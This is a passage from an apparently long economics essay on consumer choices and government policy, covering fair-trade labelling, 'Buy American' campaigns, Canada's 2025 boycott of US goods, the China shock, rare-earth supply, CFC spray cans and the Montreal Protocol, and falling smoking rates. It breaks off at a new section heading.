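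Hiscox and Smyth found a stronger response at ABC Carpet and Home, an expensive furnishings store in Manhattan. In 2005 the store labelled one brand of candles and one brand of towels as made under fair labour conditions, and left similar brands beside them unlabelled. Sales of the labelled brands rose by about 10% at the old prices. When the store also raised their prices by 10% to 20%, sales rose by 16% to 33%. Customers may have found the claim more believable when the product cost more, or taken the higher price as a sign of quality. The researchers warn that the store's customers can afford high prices and may care more than most people about social causes.

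Labels matter less to shoppers who are looking for a bargain. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira labelled the two most popular coffees in an American grocery chain as Fair Trade, and sales of both rose by almost 10%. Sales of the more expensive coffee then held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%.

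In a 1999 survey that Hiscox and Smyth cite, 76% of Americans said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it was certified as not made in a sweatshop. The field experiments suggest that the share of shoppers who would pay extra in an ordinary shop is well below that, but well above the zero that van Meer found. The price difference in those experiments was also much smaller in dollars than in van Meer's test. A 40% premium on a pair of socks is less than two dollars, which a customer can pay without changing any other plans.

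### "Buy American" in the 1970s and 1980s

American unions and manufacturers spent years trying to get shoppers to care where goods were made. In 1975 the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union began running television advertisements in which its members sang "Look for the union label". Car workers put "Buy American" stickers on their bumpers, and some union halls banned foreign cars from their parking lots. In the mid-1980s textile and clothing companies paid for a celebrity advertising campaign called "Crafted with Pride in U.S.A."

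The campaigns don't seem to have changed much. Imports rose from about 15% of new cars sold in the US in 1970 to about 27% in 1980. Drivers wanted smaller cars after petrol became expensive, and the Japanese ones were often cheaper to run and more reliable, so buying American often meant giving up reliability as well as money. Imports might have grown even faster without the campaigns, but we can't tell from the sales figures.

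Richard Ettenson, Janet Wagner and Gary Gaeth (1988) came closer to measuring an effect by asking students, before and after the launch of the "Crafted with Pride" advertisements, to judge clothes that differed in price, country of origin and other features. Origin had only a small influence on their choices, and the campaign did not increase it. But students were not the union's most likely supporters, and older shoppers may have responded more. In Gallup's 2007 poll, people aged 50 and over were about 20 percentage points more likely than younger adults to say they would pay extra for American clothes.

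Retailers could also use the slogan without making many changes to what they sold. Walmart began a "Buy American" programme in 1985 and moved some orders to domestic suppliers, but in 1992 NBC's *Dateline* filmed clothes from Bangladesh under "Made in the USA" signs in Walmart stores. The historian Dana Frank argues in *Buy American* (1999) that such campaigns directed workers' anger at foreigners and away from the American companies that were moving production abroad.

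### Canadians stop buying American

Canadians responded very differently to American goods in 2025. On 1 February President Trump ordered a 25% tariff on most imports from Canada, after weeks of suggesting that the country should become the 51st US state. Canadians began to cancel trips and look for other countries' products in the shops. Statistics Canada counts how many residents drive home from the US each month, and the numbers fell at once:

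| Month in 2025 | Canadians' return trips by car, compared with the same month in 2024 |
|---|---|
| February | −23% |
| March | −32% |
| April | −35% |
| May | −38% |
| June | −33% |
| July | −37% |

Air trips fell too, by about a quarter in July. The Canadian dollar was weak in February and March, which made American holidays more expensive, but by July it was worth about 73 US cents, the same as a year earlier, and car trips were still down by more than a third. Fear may explain some of the fall, because newspapers were reporting that US border officers had detained foreign travellers. Even so, few consumer protests have changed behaviour so much for so long.

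Year-on-year comparisons are harder to interpret from February 2026, because both of the months being compared fall within the boycott. If trips fall by 35% in one year and rise by 5% in the next, they are still almost a third below their original level.

Sales of American alcohol fell even further. In most Canadian provinces, a public agency controls much of the trade in wine and spirits, and in early March several of these agencies took American products off the shelves. Ontario's agency had been selling almost C$1 billion worth of these products a year. According to the trade association Spirits Canada, sales of American spirits across the country fell by 66% between 5 March and the end of April. The chief executive of Brown-Forman, which makes Jack Daniel's, called the removals "worse than a tariff". Sales of Canadian spirits also fell, by about 6%, so drinkers did not simply replace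 bourbon with Canadian whisky.

The alcohol figures mainly reflect a decision by provincial governments to stop sales. Travel is better evidence of individual choice because people could still cross the border.

### Why this boycott changed purchases

The tariffs and the talk of annexation gave Canadians a sudden reason to act and a date to start. By contrast, offshoring closed American factories one at a time over decades, and no single purchase or announcement marked the change. But anger can fade quickly. In 2003 many Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that sales fell by 26% at the peak, but by only 13% over the first six months. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues found no effect once they allowed for a decline that had already begun and the usual drop after Christmas. That objection applies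 less to the Canadian travel figures, which compare each month with the same month a year before.

Canadians could also tell what to avoid. A driver who crosses into Maine knows she is spending money in the US. Groceries are harder to judge, because an American company may make its ketchup in Canada while a Canadian one imports the tomatoes. Under Canadian guidelines, "Product of Canada" requires at least 98% Canadian content, but "Made in Canada" requires only 51%. Supermarkets helped by putting maple leaves on shelf labels, and the grocery chain Loblaw put a "T" on products that tariffs had made more expensive.

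Canadians often had close, cheap alternatives. A family that gave up a weekend in Vermont could spend it in Quebec, or stay at home and save the money. Van Meer's customers, by contrast, would have had to pay $110 more for a showerhead that worked no better. Protesting was harder for Canadians when they had no good substitute, as with fresh vegetables in winter, many of which come from California. And most of what Canada buys from the US, such as car parts, machinery and fuel, is ordered by businesses rather than shoppers.

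Finally, people could see that others were taking part. People tend to underestimate how many others would pay to fight climate change, but a Canadian who saw an empty shelf where the bourbon used to be, or read about half-empty border car parks, had less reason to think she was acting alone. She could still be tempted to free ride, since one cancelled holiday has almost no effect on American policy. But many Canadians may have wanted to punish the US or show loyalty to Canada, and a person can get satisfaction from doing that with her own purchase whether or not the policy changes.

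The policy did not soften during those first months, and on 1 August 2025 Trump raised the tariff to 35%. Goods that met the terms of the North American trade agreement remained exempt.

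## Offshoring policy since 1990: what was foreseen and when governments acted

A tariff applies to every buyer, so it can protect a factory even when few shoppers would pay extra for what it makes. But for most of the period since 1990, American policy made importing easier. The most important decision came in 2000, when Congress voted to give China permanent normal trade relations. Unions warned that this would eliminate hundreds of thousands of factory jobs, while many prominent economists expected the losses to be small.

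### What people expected before the vote

An earlier, exaggerated warning had made the unions easier to dismiss. In a 1992 presidential debate, the businessman Ross Perot predicted a "giant sucking sound" of jobs moving to Mexico if the US joined the North American Free Trade Agreement. The agreement took effect in 1994, and US factory employment rose over the next four years. Some towns that competed with Mexican goods suffered, but jobs did not leave on the scale Perot had predicted.

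Chinese goods already faced low American tariffs in 2000, but Congress could withdraw the low rates each year. The new law would make them permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and China would cut its own tariffs in return. In *Statement on Permanent Normal Trade Relations With China*, Clinton (2000) argued that only China would have to open its market further, which meant "more jobs, growth, and exports for Americans".

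The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China’s Accession* (1999) estimated that China's tariff cuts would raise US imports from China by about 7% and exports to China by about 10%. It forecast that American clothing and footwear production would shrink by 1% to 2%, and that the effect on the whole economy would be "positive, but minor".

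In 2000, 149 economists, including 13 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter supporting China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The letter said entry would raise living standards in China and its trading partners, and did not mention job losses (USINFO, *U.S. Economists Sign Letter Supporting China's WTO Entry*, 2000). When the government released the letter, Robert Solow, one of the laureates, said that some jobs would move to China but that the gains were so much larger that "it's not even close" (White House, *Press Briefing by Gene Sperling, Director of the National Economic Council*, 2000). He thought unions opposed the deal because workers who lose their jobs to imports complain, while those who gain from trade never notice.

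The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with union links, used the commission's own figures to reach the opposite conclusion, assuming that imports and exports would grow at roughly the estimated rates every year. In February 2000 its economist Robert Scott forecast in *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal* that 817,000 jobs would be lost over ten years. That May, the EPI's *China and the States* raised the forecast to 872,091 jobs lost between 1999 and 2010, 742,201 of them in manufacturing.

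The commission had estimated a one-off change, and Hufbauer and Rosen (2000), in *American Access to China's Market*, called the extrapolation absurd. They argued that Chinese goods were mostly replacing imports from other countries, and that imports from China would grow about as much whether or not Congress passed the law. The Cato Institute's *Economic Policy Institute Publishes Flawed China Job Loss Estimates* also objected that the forecast treated every Chinese import as a loss of American production.

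The House passed the bill by 237 votes to 197 in May, with most Democrats against it, and the Senate passed it by 83 to 15 in September.

### Whose forecast was closer

Trade with China grew much faster than even the opponents had forecast. The forecasts in the table are the EPI's. The actual figures are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference.

| US trade with China | Forecast for 2010 | Actual figure for 2010 |
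|---|---|---|
| Imports, compared with 1999 | 2.0 times | 4.5 times |
| Exports, compared with 1999 | 2.9 times | 7.0 times |
| Deficit | $131 billion | $273 billion |

The forecast of job losses was also too low, if anything. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that growing competition from China eliminated about 985,000 US factory jobs between 1999 and 2011. Including losses in other industries, they put the total at 2.0 to 2.4 million.

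The EPI was right about the direction and roughly right about the scale, but some of its reasoning was poor. It warned that China would probably devalue its currency, which instead rose by more than a fifth against the dollar between 2005 and 2010. The EPI's later count of 3.36 million lost jobs, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The US Trade Deficit With China Has Cost 3.4 Million US Jobs* (2018), can't confirm the original forecast, because the EPI produced both figures by converting the trade deficit directly into jobs.

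The commission's 7% estimate is harder to judge because it covered only what China's tariff cuts would add to imports, not total imports. The commission identified the right industries, but it assumed that the deal would change little on the American side apart from textile quotas, since US tariffs on Chinese goods would stay the same.

### Why a law that changed no tariffs moved factories

*The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) showed why that assumption was wrong. If Congress had refused a yearly renewal, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have jumped from 4% to 37%, and the tariff on toys to 70%. The House voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to withdraw the low rates, so companies took the threat seriously.

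Suppose a toy company can spend $15 million to move production to China and save $2 million a year. If the low tariff is permanent, the savings are worth $25 million today at a discount rate of 8%, so the company should move. If there is a 10% chance each year that Congress will raise the tariff and end the savings for good, they are worth only $10 million, and the company should stay. Removing that threat would lead the company to move, even if the tariff it paid never changed.

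To test this, Pierce and Schott ranked industries by the size of the threatened tariff increase. An industry three-quarters of the way up the ranking lost about 8% more of its jobs than one a quarter of the way up. Imports from China also rose most in the products that had faced the largest threat, although Hufbauer and Rosen had expected the law to make little difference to imports from China. The European Union had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980, and the same industries there showed no such pattern after 2000.

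US factory employment had fluctuated around 18 million since 1965. It fell by 18% between March 2001 and March 2007, before the financial crisis.

### Comparing one town with another

Economists call the rise in Chinese imports and its effects on jobs and places the China shock. They measure its local effects by comparing places that made different things. A place's exposure is:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in China's share of that industry's US market)

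For example, suppose Chinese furniture gains an extra 10% of the American market. A town with 30% of its workers in furniture has an exposure of 3 percentage points, and one with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. If factory jobs, as a share of the working-age population, then fall by 5 points in the first town and 0.8 in the second, each additional point of exposure is associated with a loss of (5 − 0.8)/(3 − 0.2), or 1.5 points.

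Imports might also rise because American furniture makers were failing for some other reason, such as poor management. To account for this, *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, used the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries, since poor management at American firms wouldn't lead Germans to buy more Chinese furniture. The paper compared 722 local labour markets and attributed about a quarter of the decline in US factory employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

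Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) later followed the same places to 2019 in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*. China's share of the US market stopped growing around 2010, but exposed places had still not recovered nine years later. They estimated that Chinese competition lowered the share of working-age people in factory jobs by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the total decline. A fall in overall employment accounted for 86% of this loss, so most of the lost factory jobs were not replaced nearby. Only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers.

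The method measures how much worse exposed places did than others, but not how the whole country did. If trade with China had raised employment by the same amount in both furniture towns, the comparison would miss it. National totals such as the 2.4 million therefore depend on further assumptions about what happened elsewhere.

### What the economists had missed

In the early 1990s, manufactured imports from developing countries were only about 2% of rich countries' output, and economists concluded that their effect on wages was modest. Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, thinks that conclusion was probably right at the time. But developing countries' manufactured exports then tripled as a share of the world economy, and the US trade deficit grew sharply. He estimates that the deficit explains more than half of the roughly 20% fall in factory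 employment between 1997 and 2005.

Krugman excuses economists for not foreseeing that growth, but faults them for studying only how trade affected broad groups, such as everyone without a college degree, when they should also have looked at particular industries and towns. Their models assumed that a furniture worker who lost her job would find another or move, so that workers across the country would share the loss. Solow's remark that trade hurts a few people "appreciably" shows that economists knew some workers would lose, but they didn't expect the losses to last for decades and spread through whole towns.

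### Automation and jobs gained elsewhere

Machines also replaced factory workers, and for much of the past century they did more than trade to shrink manufacturing's share of employment. Automation explains the sudden drop after 2000 less well, because productivity had been rising for decades while the number of factory jobs stayed fairly steady. It also can't easily explain why industries that had faced a larger tariff threat lost more jobs in the US but not in Europe. Pierce and Schott found, however, that surviving factories in exposed industries came to rely more on machinery, so Chinese competition may have caused some of the job losses from automation.

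Trade also created jobs. *US Exports and Employment* (Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu, 2019) found that growing exports largely offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. But it counted exports to the whole world, and many of those would have grown even if China had stayed closed to trade. A new job in another state that required a degree also did little for a displaced worker.

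Some economists think the subject gets too much attention. Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, a reply to Krugman, argues that trade was one of the weakest of many forces that moved income towards the richest Americans. Even if that is true of inequality nationally, there is evidence that some towns suffered badly.

### Cheaper goods

Shoppers gained from the same competition that closed factories. Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, found that consumer prices in a product category fell by 1.91% when China's share of the US market for that category rose by one percentage point. They estimate that by 2007 lower prices were worth $1,500 a year to the average household, and proportionally somewhat more to poor households. The total gain came to $411,464 for each displaced job, compared with average pay of about $40,000 a year in those industries.

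That ratio depends on how many jobs were lost. With about 116 million households, the yearly gain is roughly $174 billion, so Jaravel and Sager must be counting only about 420,000 jobs. Dividing the same gain by the 2.4 million jobs in the highest estimate from Acemoglu and colleagues gives about $72,000 per job, which is still well above a year's pay. But more than half of the gain came from lower prices for American-made goods, as domestic companies facing new competition cut their profit margins, and the companies' owners lost what shoppers gained from those cuts. Without that part, the gain is less than $36,000 per job. This comparison is somewhat unfair to trade, because the higher job count runs to 2011, by which time the gains to shoppers had probably grown, and because many displaced workers found other work.

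Autor and colleagues used several estimates of the average gain to work out how many Americans lived in areas that lost overall:

| Average gain in real income from trade with China | Share of population in areas that lost overall |
|---|---|
| 0.22% | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 6.3% |

The smallest gain comes from standard trade models, which ignore the cuts in profit margins. The largest uses one of Jaravel and Sager's lower price estimates. Their 1.91% estimate would imply a gain of about 1.7% and even fewer losing areas. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects* reports only the 6.3% figure, which makes the losses look more limited than the full range does. All these figures are area averages, so they don't show the losses of people who lost their jobs in areas that gained.

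People in poorer countries gained much more. About two-thirds of China's population lived in extreme poverty in 1990, by the World Bank's measure, and almost nobody did by 2020. Exports were only one reason, since farm reforms and the growth of private business had begun to raise incomes long before China joined the WTO. Still, the US International Trade Commission expected China's tariff cuts to add 4%, or about $44 billion, to China's economy, and less than $2 billion to the much richer American one. If a Chinese worker's income counts as much as an American's, it is hard to call this trade a mistake.

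### If it was a good bargain badly shared

The evidence is consistent with most people gaining a little, many poor people gaining a lot and some American towns losing heavily. If so, shoppers who bought Chinese goods were not making the same mistake as the million buyers of the $100 product, who all ended up worse off. A shopper who switches to a cheaper sofa gains part of what the old seller loses, while the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide benefits no one. But some of the losses from offshoring also benefit no one, because a worker who stays unemployed for years produces nothing in that time.

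On this view, the government failed mainly by not compensating the people who lost out. It had a programme for this, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which had paid for retraining and income support since 1962. The programme usually cost around $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the estimated gain to shoppers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2013 that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government benefit payments in an area by $58 per person, of which the programme supplied 23 cents. Research cited by Jaravel and Sager found large gains for workers who got help, so the programme's small size was a bigger problem than its design. It stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

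Presidents could also have slowed the change. Until 2013 a special rule let them restrict surges of Chinese imports. The trade commission recommended this to George W. Bush four times, and he refused each time. In 2009 Barack Obama used the rule to put a tariff on Chinese tyres. Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry later estimated that the tariff saved at most 1,200 jobs and cost American buyers about $900,000 a year per job saved, far more than paying the workers directly would have cost.

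### Rare earths and the risk of relying on one supplier

Even if trade makes both countries richer, it can leave one dependent on the other. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. The Mountain Pass mine in California was once the main source, but it closed in 2002 because of cheap Chinese competition and environmental problems. By 2010 China was mining about 97% of the world's supply.

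In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim. Japanese companies soon reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped, and the interruption lasted about two months. China denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how complete the interruption was, but prices rose sharply.

Japan set aside about ¥100 billion, then worth over $1 billion, for recycling, stockpiles, substitutes and new mines, so that another disruption to its rare earth supply would do less damage. In 2011 a state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer, and later eased its loan terms when low prices brought it close to bankruptcy. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, although Japan still relied on China for almost all of the scarcer "heavy"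 rare earths.

The US mostly relied on trade law and private investors. It joined Japan and the EU in a WTO complaint against China's export limits, and won in 2014. China dropped its quotas, prices fell, and the American company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt in 2015. A new owner restarted the mine, but for years sent most of its output to China for processing.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. In October China announced much broader controls, which covered some products that other countries make with Chinese materials. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, but the April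 licences remained. In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen the Japanese military. Japan was still exposed to such controls, although its efforts had reduced the risk.

In July 2025 the American government adopted an approach close to Japan's. It agreed to buy a $400 million stake in the owner of Mountain Pass. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. In February 2026 it announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals. But the large magnet factory planned under the July deal is not due to open until 2028, and China still makes about 90% of the world's rare earth magnets.

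This protection would have cost buyers little. An electric car contains roughly half a kilogram of these metals, so paying $50 a kilogram more would add about $25 to its cost. But one carmaker's orders can't keep a mine open, and if the mine survives, competitors who bought cheaper Chinese magnets can still buy from it in a crisis. Because each company has a reason to free ride, a government had to pay. Japan's government did so within months of losing its supply, but the US government waited until the US had lost its own.

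### Tariffs, subsidies and factory jobs

American policy towards imports changed sharply in 2018, when President Trump raised tariffs on steel, aluminium and more than half of Chinese imports. That was 17 years after China joined the WTO and eight years after its share of the American market stopped growing. President Biden kept most of these tariffs. The table gives average factory employment in the year of each main decision.

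| Year | Decision | US factory jobs, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Free trade agreement with Mexico and Canada takes effect | 17.0 |
| 2000 | Congress votes for permanent normal trade relations with China | 17.3 |
| 2009 | Tariff on Chinese tyres | 11.8 |
| 2018 | Tariffs on steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods | 12.7 |
| 2022 | Subsidies for chip factories | 12.8 |
| 2025 | Tariffs on imports from most countries | 12.7 |

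The 2018 tariffs did not bring back the lost jobs. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs had no clear effect on employment in the places they protected, while other countries' retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Residents of the protected places still became more likely to vote Republican. Perhaps they valued a government that seemed to take their side, even if it didn't help them find work.

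The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had a different purpose, which was to protect the supply of advanced computer chips. Taiwan makes about 90% of them, and a war or blockade could cut off the supply. The act provided $39 billion to build and expand chip factories in the US, as well as a 25% tax credit. The Taiwanese company TSMC received a grant of up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona, where it expected to employ about 6,000 people. That is up to $1.1 million per job, which is a poor return if the aim is employment but may be reasonable as insurance against losing the chips.

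In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of at least 10% on most imports. He raised the rate on Chinese goods to 145% in April, then cut it to 30% in May. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of these tariffs did not authorise them, and he began to replace them under other laws. Such changes weaken a tariff's effect on investment, because a company won't spend $15 million on an American factory that needs the tariff to make money if the tariff may be gone in a year. Yearly votes in Congress once kept some factories from moving to China for the same reason.

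Factory employment fell slightly during 2025, to about 12.6 million by the start of 2026. Hanson (2026) concludes in *Righting Globalization’s Wrongs* that recent tariffs have done little for jobs or earnings in the regions that Chinese competition hurt. Krugman had warned in 2019 that reversing globalization would cause new disruption, because companies and workers had made millions of decisions assuming that trade would stay open.

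Hanson would instead spend money on training and investment in the distressed places, and check whether each scheme works. He warns against tax breaks to attract large companies, which often cost a great deal per job. Waiting for a region to adjust can also work, but slowly. Pittsburgh took more than a generation to replace its steel mills with hospitals, life sciences and robotics.

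## Spray cans and cigarettes: two products people bought less of

In most of the cases so far, buyers changed little and governments acted late. We can't tell what causes delay by looking only at cases where it happened. For example, before blaming industry-funded campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence, we would need to check whether other industries had run such campaigns and still lost within a few years. Americans bought fewer spray cans in the 1970s and, over a much longer period, gave up most of their cigarettes. Manufacturers of both products disputed the science, as oil companies later did with climate change.

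### How a spray can damages the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases to cool refrigerators and to push hairspray and deodorant out of cans. CFCs suited both jobs because they don't burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything.

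That stability also makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, and rain doesn't wash them out, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms (Cl), which start two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One reaction with a chlorine atom turns ozone (O₃) into ordinary oxygen. A second reaction frees the chlorine atom, which can then attack more ozone. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*, an article from the 1970s.

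*Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the US Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, estimated that each 1% loss of ozone would cause about 6,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the US. If companies kept releasing CFCs at the 1972 rate, the expected loss was about 7%, or about 42,000 extra cases a year. Ozone would keep falling for about a decade after the releases stopped, and might take more than a century to recover.

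One person's deodorant did almost no damage to the ozone layer. American spray cans released 511 million pounds of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1973, and between 1.5 and 1.8 billion cans contained them. That comes to about 140 grams per can, or roughly one part in five or six billion of the world's yearly CFC emissions. A shopper who cared only about protecting her own skin therefore had no reason to change brands.

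### Who cut the use of CFCs in spray cans

Sales of spray cans grew by 10.5% in 1972 but fell by 5% to 10% in 1974, the year of the warning. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and the industry paid for research and publicity to defend itself.

One large customer, the household products company S. C. Johnson, broke with the others on 17 June 1975, when it announced that it had removed CFCs from all its production lines. According to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the company bought full-page advertisements to explain the decision and put "Use with confidence" on its labels. It gave up some foreign markets where it had no alternative ready, including the British antiperspirant market, which it had led. But its new propellants, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest gases available and saved it millions of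 dollars. The change was also easier for S. C. Johnson than for a cosmetics company, because most household sprays already used other gases, while more than 90% of the CFCs in spray cans went into personal products.

The table compares sales before the warning with those shortly before the federal ban. The 1977 sales figures come from an announcement by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The quantities of gas come from *Fluorocarbons*, Hoffmann and Klauder's environmental impact statement for the Food and Drug Administration.

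| US spray cans | 1973 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Cans sold per year | 3.0 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Share containing CFCs | 50% to 60% | 33% to 50% |
| CFCs released | 511 million pounds | About 300 million pounds |

On a rough estimate from these figures, people buying fewer sprays account for about half of the reduction in CFC releases before the ban. Total sales fell by a fifth. If sales of sprays with and without CFCs had fallen at the same rate, releases would also have dropped by a fifth, to about 409 million pounds. The remaining drop of 109 million pounds would then come from a move to cans without CFCs, partly because companies changed the gas and partly because shoppers chose different brands.

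Shoppers may have been responsible for more of the decline than this, since sales had been growing quickly before 1974, or for less, since the US was in recession for much of 1974 and 1975. Companies acted partly because of regulators, who announced in October 1976 that they would phase out most CFC sprays. Oregon and Minnesota passed their own bans. Hoffmann and Klauder attribute the decline to public concern and to a 1977 industry advertising campaign that promoted other kinds of dispenser.

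The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American consumers cut their demand for sprays by more than half, but the official counts imply a much smaller drop. Even a drop of a fifth is a large response to a harm that nobody had yet measured in the atmosphere.

It helped that the change saved buyers money. Products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less, according to the CPSC, whereas in the earlier example of two products the harmful one was cheaper. Buyers who switched to a roll-on deodorant or a pump gave up only the fine, dry mist of a CFC spray. Some people evidently valued the mist more than the 8 to 19 cents, since they hadn't switched before 1974, but the loss was small. Sunstein adds that people could easily picture skin cancer and the loss of a protective shield.

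A cheap alternative was not enough to make people give up spray cans. Europeans had access to the same research, and roll-ons worked just as well there. Yet manufacturers in the European Community filled 1.867 billion cans in 1977, almost as many as the 1.874 billion they filled in 1976. Kendall, Bevington and Crayston (1978), in *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons*, also found that sales of the two main CFCs there were slightly higher in 1977 than in 1974. The European public took less interest in the issue than Americans, whose newspapers and television had covered the danger heavily, and European governments asked companies for voluntary restraint.

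The federal ban took effect in stages from October 1978. By then many manufacturers had already changed propellants, and EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) predicted that consumers might not notice any difference. Spray cans had been releasing about 300 million pounds of CFCs a year, and EPA (1993) estimated that the ban still cut the use of CFCs in sprays by about 95%.

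Americans eventually went back to spray cans. Manufacturers filled 2.989 billion of them in 1992, about as many as Americans had bought in 1973, according to an industry survey quoted in POGO's *Aerosols Give Big Business and Public Big Boom* (1994). People could buy them again because the cans no longer contained the gas that had worried them.

### Refrigerators and air conditioners

Nobody organised a similar move away from refrigerators. Shoppers could stop using hairspray, but they still needed to keep food cold. The industry told the federal task force that it knew of no suitable replacement refrigerant for most cooling uses. The older refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were toxic, and some could burn.

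DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s, but these were either too toxic or too expensive. The company expected the usable ones to cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained legal. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and plastic foam had more than offset the drop in American spray cans.

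The extra cost to households would have been small. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a replacement gas at ten times the price would have added $18, or 3%. Some buyers might have paid that, but no manufacturer offered them the choice, and no chemical company would build a factory for a gas that so few customers were certain to buy. Regulation could create a market for the replacement by removing the cheaper gas.

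### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Models had predicted a slow decline, and researchers disagreed about whether CFCs had caused this sudden one. The "hole" nevertheless put ozone loss back in the news, and in September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs.

DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. The fall in spray sales had left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices, after inflation, did not rise for more than a decade. DuPont could expect higher profits from the replacements, which few competitors could make, but it could sell them only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the result as a coalition of "the green and the greedy". Shoppers had unintentionally contributed to it by making CFCs less profitable in the 1970s, which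 gave DuPont less reason to defend them in the 1980s.

The American government also expected to gain. Officials forecast that ozone loss would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and the president's economic advisers concluded that preventing them was worth far more than the controls would cost. The low discount rate that officials used mattered because many of the victims had not been born. Sunstein points out that on these figures the US would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. It therefore had no reason to free ride. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone, ten years before its unanimous vote against a Kyoto-style climate treaty.

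In September 1987 the US and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production and imports of the main CFCs by 1998. It gave developing countries ten extra years and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company could not move its factory to one of them and sell the gas back. Governments later replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Industrialised countries officially ended production on 31 December 1995, according to the Clinton White House. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, compared with 27 years for the first climate treaty, and it set binding limits from the start.

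The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists are due to submit the next one on 31 December 2026, according to the timetable for NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

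### Smoking before and after 1964

The warning to smokers concerned their own health. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Only two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer (647 to 2) as among the other patients (622 to 27). Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar evidence from American hospitals the same year.

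Americans at first bought fewer cigarettes after magazines and newspapers reported the research. Sales fell from about 3,890 per adult in 1952 to 3,550 in 1954. They then recovered, reaching a record 4,345 in 1963, or about 12 a day for every adult, including nonsmokers.

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Sales per adult dropped by about 3.5% that year, but rose again in each of the next two. The share of adults who smoked fell over decades, as the National Health Interview Survey shows:

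| Year | US adults who smoked |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42% |
| 1980 | 33% |
| 1990 | 26% |
| 2000 | 23% |
| 2010 | 19% |
| 2020 | 13% |
| 2024 | 10% |

Theodore Holford and colleagues (2014) estimated that efforts to reduce smoking prevented eight million early deaths in the US between 1964 and 2012. Over the same period, smoking killed almost 18 million Americans.

### What made people smoke less

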